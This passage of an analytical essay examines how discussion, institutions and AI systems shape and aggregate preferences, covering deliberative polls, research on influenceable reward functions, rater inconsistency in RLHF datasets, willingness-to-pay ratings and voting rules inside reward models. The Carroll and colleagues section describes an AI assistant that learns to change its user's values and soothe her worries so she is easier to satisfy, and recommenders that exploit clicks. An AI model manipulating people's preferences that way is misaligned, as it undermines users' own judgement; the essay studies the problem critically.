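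For each issue, the researchers found the single line that fitted the most participants and measured the share who fitted it. The table shows the average share for 13 issues, grouped by how much public attention each had already received.

| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 7 | 49% | 63% |
| Moderate | 3 | 31% | 42% |
| A lot | 3 | 75% | 74% |

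The largest rise, from 52% to 80%, was for tax sharing in New Haven. The starting figures aren't fully comparable, because a line fits more people by chance when there are fewer options, and the issues with a lot of attention had only three options. After a rough adjustment, discussion still had the largest effect on issues that had received little attention and no clear effect on the ones people already knew well.

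List and colleagues argue that participants learned a lot and did not just copy the rankings of politicians or experts they liked. The share of factual questions participants answered correctly rose by 22 percentage points on average. Among those who knew most at the end, the share whose rankings fitted one line rose by 15 points, compared with 5 points among the rest. This supports the idea that learning matters, but people who pick up facts quickly may also be better at picking up cues from politicians and experts. The evidence that discussion itself had an effect is firmer. In New Haven, half of the participants discussed tax sharing first and half discussed the local airport first. Each half's rankings on tax sharing moved towards one line mostly or entirely in the period when that half discussed it.

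The line that fitted most people's preferences changed during the weekend for eight of the 13 issues, so a line that fits at the end was not necessarily there at the start. If the briefing materials present electricity as a trade-off between cost and clean air, participants may arrange the options that way and give less attention to jobs or the landscape. The majority then has a clear favourite partly because of how the organisers described the choice.

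### Pressure from the group

People may also change their answers to please others in the room, or give way to whoever talks most. A valuation from such a discussion would reflect the most confident participants' values.

Deliberative polls have some protection against this. Moderators try to stop anyone from dominating and don't steer people towards a consensus. Participants finish by filling in surveys on their own instead of voting, according to a report in Democracy Journal. List and colleagues' results are also evidence against strong pressure to agree. The chance that two randomly chosen participants had the same first choice fell for nine of the 13 issues, and by about 5 percentage points on average.

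This is a good reply to the claim that everyone drifts towards one popular answer, but it doesn't rule out pressure within the small groups. If one group talked itself into wind power and another into conservation, each could become more uniform while the whole sample became more divided. Researchers could check this by measuring agreement within each group before and after discussion.

### Making people easier to satisfy

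Unlike the organisers of a fair discussion, an agency that a legislature judges by satisfaction surveys has a stake in what people end up wanting. It can score well by giving people more of what they want, or by getting them to want what it can easily supply.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this incentive in AI systems. In its example, a user named Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its designers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. She ends up truly content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

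Their model resembles Parkes and Procaccia's, but what changes is one person's way of evaluating things, including her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. They call it θ. Since the same event can earn a different reward under each θ, the designer has to say which θ should judge each step. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the model could also cover the changing values of a group, so we can apply it to the town. Over five years, the totals are:

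| Values that judge each year | Park | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Those people have at the start | 150 | 90 |
| Those people have in that year | 150 | 162 |
| Those people have at the end | 150 | 180 |

The second row resembles a website that recommends whatever will earn the most clicks over time, because users click according to what they want at that moment. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple model with two sets of values and no way to change back, changing people always scores higher on this objective if the period is long enough and the average reward is higher after the change. In the town, 36 is more than 30, and the road pulls ahead in the fourth year. They extend the argument to many systems trained on people's ratings.

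Judging everything by people's initial values avoids the incentive to build the road, but it can cause other problems. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his initial values would push him to become a poet and then to remain one. If a person already believes in conspiracy theories when the assistant learns his values, it would try to keep him believing them.

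Looking only at the next step doesn't reliably help either. A misleading headline gets a click today but loses the reader's trust later, so a system that ignores later effects has an incentive to use it.

### A rule that every set of values accepts

Carroll and colleagues also propose a more cautious rule. A policy is acceptable only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of values that the person could come to have. Write EU_θ for the expected total reward as judged by θ. The condition is then

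EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ.

Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one that no other passing policy can beat for one θ without doing worse for another. This rule resembles Bernheim and Rangel's proposal to accept only judgements that hold under every frame, and like that proposal, it often gives no answer.

If the land is empty and worth nothing to anyone, the rule allows either the park or the road, because each is better than nothing by today's values and by the values people would have after living with a road. The rule doesn't choose between them, because neither is better than the other by both sets of values. If the park is already there, replacing it with the road fails by today's values, so the town has to keep the park. Replacing an existing road with the park fails by the later values. The result therefore depends on what is already there. Carroll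 and colleagues acknowledge that in many cases the rule would allow only inaction.

### Limits on how preferences may change

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and propose to govern that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They call the approach Constructive Alignment. A system would still try to improve people's well-being, but within five limits:

1. It should not increase conflict among a person's immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values.
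2. Looking back at the end, the person should not strongly regret how things went.
3. Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline.
4. Factual errors that shape her preferences should not grow.
5. When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The proposal is a mathematical sketch that nobody has tested on real users, and it leaves open the numbers that determine how much it would allow. In the town, the road raises each resident's value for a road by 6 and lowers their value for a park by 6, a total shift of 12. A yearly limit of 10 on such shifts would forbid the road, and a limit of 15 would permit it.

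The baseline matters just as much. Kanwal and Tran say it might be minimal interference in some settings and a human tutor in education. They admit that comparing people with how they would have been without intervention does not suit cases such as addiction or discrimination, where leaving preferences alone does harm. They also grant that deciding which changes are improvements requires moral judgements beyond their framework.

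### What makes a change acceptable

The limit on regret is the least helpful of the five to the town, because the residents would endorse either decision afterwards. It also lets the changed person judge the change, which is what makes Alice's case troubling. The limit on factual errors is more useful because it distinguishes manipulating residents with false accident figures from letting them learn that ambulances now arrive in half the time. But it doesn't cover residents who get used to the road without believing anything false.

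Stability is another possible standard. *Network Preference Dynamics using Lattice Theory* (Riess, Henselman-Petrusek and colleagues, 2023) models people who start with incomplete rankings and revise them after hearing their neighbours' rankings. For example, a woman who prefers a wetland to a library may learn that her neighbour prefers the library to a road. If she adopts his comparison, she also comes to prefer the wetland to the road. Riess and colleagues suggest that people's "true" preferences may be the ones that no longer change as this continues. But such a process can have several stable outcomes. In the town, people who live with a park keep preferring parks and people who live with a road keep preferring roads, so both sets of values are stable.

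A more promising standard is what people think of the change beforehand. A student may sign up for a course in order to learn to love opera, although she finds it dull now. A man may want a website never to show him conspiracy theories because he might come to believe them. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical example can describe welcome or unwelcome influence, depending on the story told with it. Their model can't directly represent people's preferences about how their own preferences change, and they suggest adding a way to do so.

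The town could ask its residents whether they would mind becoming people who prefer a road. Some would have a clear answer, and the agency would have good reason to respect it. Others would not know without having lived with a road, and any answer they gave might depend on the question's wording. A trial would give them that experience, but it would also change their values. After a year's trial of either the road or the park, they would vote to keep whichever they had, so whoever chose the trial would decide the outcome.

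## Ratings by many people as a guide for AI systems

Companies that build chatbots also combine many people's judgements, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters read two answers from a language model (a program that writes text) to the same message and pick the better one. The company trains a second program, the reward model, to predict these picks by giving each answer a score. The company then adjusts the language model to write answers that score higher. This procedure assumes that each rater has a preference between the answers, that the task measures it, and that combining the ratings of people who disagree recovers a signal they share.

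Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. Write *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) for the scores of two answers. Then

probability that a rater prefers *a* to *b* = 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))).

If 75% of raters prefer *a*, its score is about 1.1 higher than the other option's. Suppose instead that only 40% of raters have a preference and the rest toss a coin. If 75% of those with a preference favour *a*, then 60% of all raters pick it, and the gap falls to 0.4. The scores would be the same if everyone had a preference and 60% favoured *a*.

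### Raters who may have no view

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was so low that many people seemed to have no stable opinion. Researchers call an answer a non-attitude when the person giving it holds no view.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should find out whether ratings express preferences before working on better ways to combine them. They accept that many ratings do, especially when one answer is clearly better. They looked for inconsistency in two datasets. In PRISM, people score a chatbot's answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful various requests are on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers compared each person's scores for pairs of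 similar items, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs the researchers count. In an appendix, they apply the same similarity threshold to a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs and find that 54.9% are inconsistent.

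The PluriHarms figure includes some reasonable differences in ratings. It comes from seven pairs of requests, and the researchers say only three pairs ask for the same thing in different words. In another pair, one request asks how a school records grades and the other asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. Raters reasonably gave these requests different average scores, 28 and 51. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the scores differed in the direction the researchers expected.

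The three equivalent pairs are a better test of description invariance. A person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of those cases. One person gave 100 to a request for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Large differences occurred in 24% of cases for the reactor pair, but only 5% for a harmless pair of questions about bank executives' education.

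### A greeting rated 10, 50 and 100

Some people in PRISM scored the same answer more than once. One of them gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues collected 44 repeats in which the two scores were at least 15 points apart, and sorted them by likely cause. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, including the greeting, because they could not think of a preference that would explain the scores. They classed 14 as constructed preferences. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as either balanced or evasive. They attributed four to misreading or confusion about the task, and one to a real but unsettled preference.

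These cases don't show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The researchers also relied on their own judgement to classify the cases. They classified all 18 repeats involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes, largely because they thought nobody could have a stable preference about such things. PRISM's raters were also scoring parts of longer conversations, so the same words may have deserved different scores at different points.

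### What happens when the less consistent raters go

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether inconsistency affects collective verdicts. They measured how much each PluriHarms rater's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with how much they varied within random sets of requests that the same person had rated. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took a majority verdict on whether it was harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 18.6% of requests.

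An appendix reports 17 changed verdicts, and 11 when the researchers drew only from the less consistent half of the raters. Some of the changes may therefore come simply from using fewer raters, and a comparison with a random half would show how many.

The measure may also penalise careful judgement. If a theme contains both mild and serious requests, someone who rates the mild ones 20 and the serious ones 90 will tend to look less consistent than someone who rates them all 95. Keeping only the consistent raters could then mean keeping the strict ones, which would also explain why their scores are higher. The researchers did not test whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better chatbot, and they call this an open question.

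Defenders of current methods can reply that a richer statistical model of noise could account for all this variation, for instance by estimating how reliable or strict each rater is. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that developers should treat different problems differently, by discarding non-attitudes, asking better questions where preferences are constructed, and fixing the task to prevent misreadings. They add that ordinary noise models are badly suited to inconsistency that goes with more lenient ratings.

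The first part of their answer is stronger. A model that estimates each rater's strictness could allow for some people scoring 13 points higher than others. But its estimates would not show which level of strictness was right, just as survey answers do not show an agency which wording avoids shifting people's values. The model would also estimate a value for the greeting even if nobody had one.

Checking for non-attitudes need not cost much. In the researchers' example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeats would miss some problems, though. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will look consistent.

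### Asking what a better answer is worth

Picking one answer over another doesn't show how strong a rater's preference is, even if that preference is stable. Suppose one version of a chatbot corrects a dangerous medical error, while another corrects the spelling in two other answers. A rater comparing the versions on all three answers would pick the second version twice and the first once, although she may care far more about the medical error.

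In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no method based only on such picks can always find the model a person likes best. Two people could make the same pick on every message but disagree about which messages matter most, and so prefer different models overall. Any such method would receive identical data from both people and choose the same model for both, so it would be wrong about one of them.

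The Bradley-Terry formula uses the share of people who prefer an answer to measure how much better it is. But nearly everyone would pick correct spelling over a mistake and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the two improvements would get similar scores. The formula relies on noise in people's choices to measure how strong their preferences are, and easy choices produce little noise however much is at stake.

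Whitfill and Slocum asked five paid raters to state their willingness to pay (WTP) for the better answer instead of the worse one. They collected more than 25,000 judgements, but the raters did not have to pay the amounts they stated. In some judgements, raters compared the improvement with a reference improvement worth 1 instead of valuing it in money. In training, a $5 improvement counts as much as five $1 improvements. To stop people who name large amounts from having more influence, the researchers divide each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, a measure of how spread out they are.

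In one experiment, two models differed on only three messages. Raters picked and priced the answers, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on willingness to pay (WTP) favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on picks. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, WTP was right 92% of the time and picks 33% (both counted as right if the rater was indifferent).

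The researchers also trained a full chatbot on the real judgements. On new pairs of answers, it favoured the better one 51.6% of the time, about as often as a chatbot trained on picks (51.1%). When they weighted each pair by its stated WTP, the gap was wider (56.7% against 52.8%).

These results suggest that the amounts contain information that picks lack, but they don't suggest that people held those values before anyone asked. In the first experiment, the same people gave the prices and the overall verdict, so an arbitrary starting point could have affected both. The researchers had also piloted several designs and expanded this one after promising results, which may have made the method look better than it is. They report agreement of about 67% between raters on a small set of shared items, but they don't report testing whether a rater would give the same amount if asked again, or if shown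 a different opening number first.

An opening number could change which model wins. Suppose a high one adds $2 to every amount:

| | Medical correction | Two spelling corrections | Model with the higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low opening number | $4 | $1.50 + $1.50 = $3 | The one with the medical correction |
| High opening number | $6 | $3.50 + $3.50 = $7 | The one with the spelling corrections |

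Dividing by the standard deviation would not prevent this, because adding $2 to every amount leaves the spread unchanged. Dividing would, however, cancel an exaggeration of, say, 21% in every answer.

Other surveys give more reason for caution. Raters may pay too little attention to how serious an error is, as people did to the number of birds saved. They also have no familiar market price to help them judge what a better paragraph from a chatbot is worth. Trading safety against spelling means comparing unlike things, and arbitrary numbers and questions changed people's rankings in such comparisons. Developers could test the method by giving raters different opening amounts and checking whether training still selects the same model.

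Whitfill and Slocum want to learn a single developer's preference. Using the amounts to represent many people would also require deciding how to compare one person's dollars with another's.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

That decision belongs to social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that applies it to AI. One result is that companies already use a voting rule, whether or not they meant to choose one. With unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative.

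Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share who prefer it to each of the others | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% to B, 60% to C | 60% |
| B | 40% to A, 100% to C | 70% |
| C | 40% to A, 0% to B | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A. Many developers first replace the raters' picks on each pair with the majority's choice, which amounts to using a different rule, the Copeland rule. It ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote, so A comes first.

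C might just be a clumsier paraphrase of B. Without C, A would beat B by 60% to 40% under either rule, so adding a worse version of B makes B the Borda winner. This matters because chatbots can produce any number of versions of the same answer. One proposed remedy gives less weight to answers that have many near-copies, but someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

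Real reward models also have to score answers that nobody has rated. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, because of this, a reward model can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first.

Researchers now compare rules by conditions like these, and by how much well-being a rule could lose by using only comparisons. One rule that does well is the maximal lottery. It picks an answer at random, using probabilities that no other set of probabilities can beat on average in a majority comparison. When majority preferences form a cycle, as in Ruth, Sam and Tess's choice between the wetland, the library and the road, it gives each of the three options a one-third chance.

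The parameter η measures how reliably raters pick the answer they like more. When η is large, the best possible policy can produce at most about η/2 times as much well-being as the maximal lottery. No rule that gets one comparison from each rater can guarantee a smaller ratio. For the Borda winner, the worst-case ratio is at least about η.

### Whether a better rule can fix a bad question

These results take as given the share of raters who prefer one answer to another. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B when asked whether an answer is "helpful", but only 45% do when asked whether it "assists the user effectively". If A and B are the only answers, the Borda count, the Copeland rule and the maximal lottery all choose A under the first wording and B under the second. The maximal lottery switches from always giving A to always giving B. Under standard training the change could be gradual, but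 Halpern and colleagues note that strong optimisation can turn a small gap in scores into a large change in what the chatbot writes.

So when the wording biases all raters in the same direction, a better rule for combining their ratings cannot correct the bias. Such a rule can still help when raters really disagree, and developers could reduce the bias by training only on comparisons that give the same result under several wordings. This would resemble Bernheim and Rangel's rule for choices that depend on the frame, and it would also leave many pairs of answers unranked.

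Collecting more answers from each rater may help more than changing the rule for combining ratings. A 50–50 split could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two camps strongly disagree, and Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person cannot distinguish these cases. Under certain conditions, two different comparisons per person reveal how preferences vary across the population. Repeating the same comparison would also help, because people with firm views would mostly give the same answer again, while people choosing at random would change theirs about half the time.

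### Asking for reasons and values

Another proposal is to collect something other than preferences. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a preference ranking records what someone would choose but not why. It treats an addiction, a passing fad and a lasting commitment alike. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, the rankings leave out the reasons the groups could debate.

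They propose "thick models of value", which would represent what people care about, why they care about it, and how their values fit together. For example, an AI assistant might learn that a user who asks about health cares more about vitality and joy than about living as long as possible. They also want these models to distinguish changes in values that people would endorse on reflection from changes caused by manipulation, which matters if AI systems can alter the preferences they learn from.

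Asking raters for their reasons could help with some of the problems in the rating data. If two raters meant different things by "helpful", a developer could see this from their explanations. A rater who scored a greeting 10 but could offer no reason probably has no preference worth learning.

But the reasons people give also depend on the question, as they did when people valued mugs. Someone may describe their values differently if an interviewer asks first about honesty rather than kindness. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that people may even respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". They also read Converse as showing that people endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, so asking people about their values could produce more non-attitudes than asking them to compare two concrete answers.

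Edelman and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. They argue that nobody can ask about every possible trade-off, so choosing which ones to ask about requires a theory of what values are. For example, to find out whether someone values integrity, an interviewer has to know that a choice between telling the truth and being kind would reveal it. They use this point against people who think preferences are free of theory, but it also applies to their own method. They describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples. A first test could be to interview the same people twice, changing the order of the questions the second time, and see whether the resulting models of their values would lead a chatbot to give the same answers.
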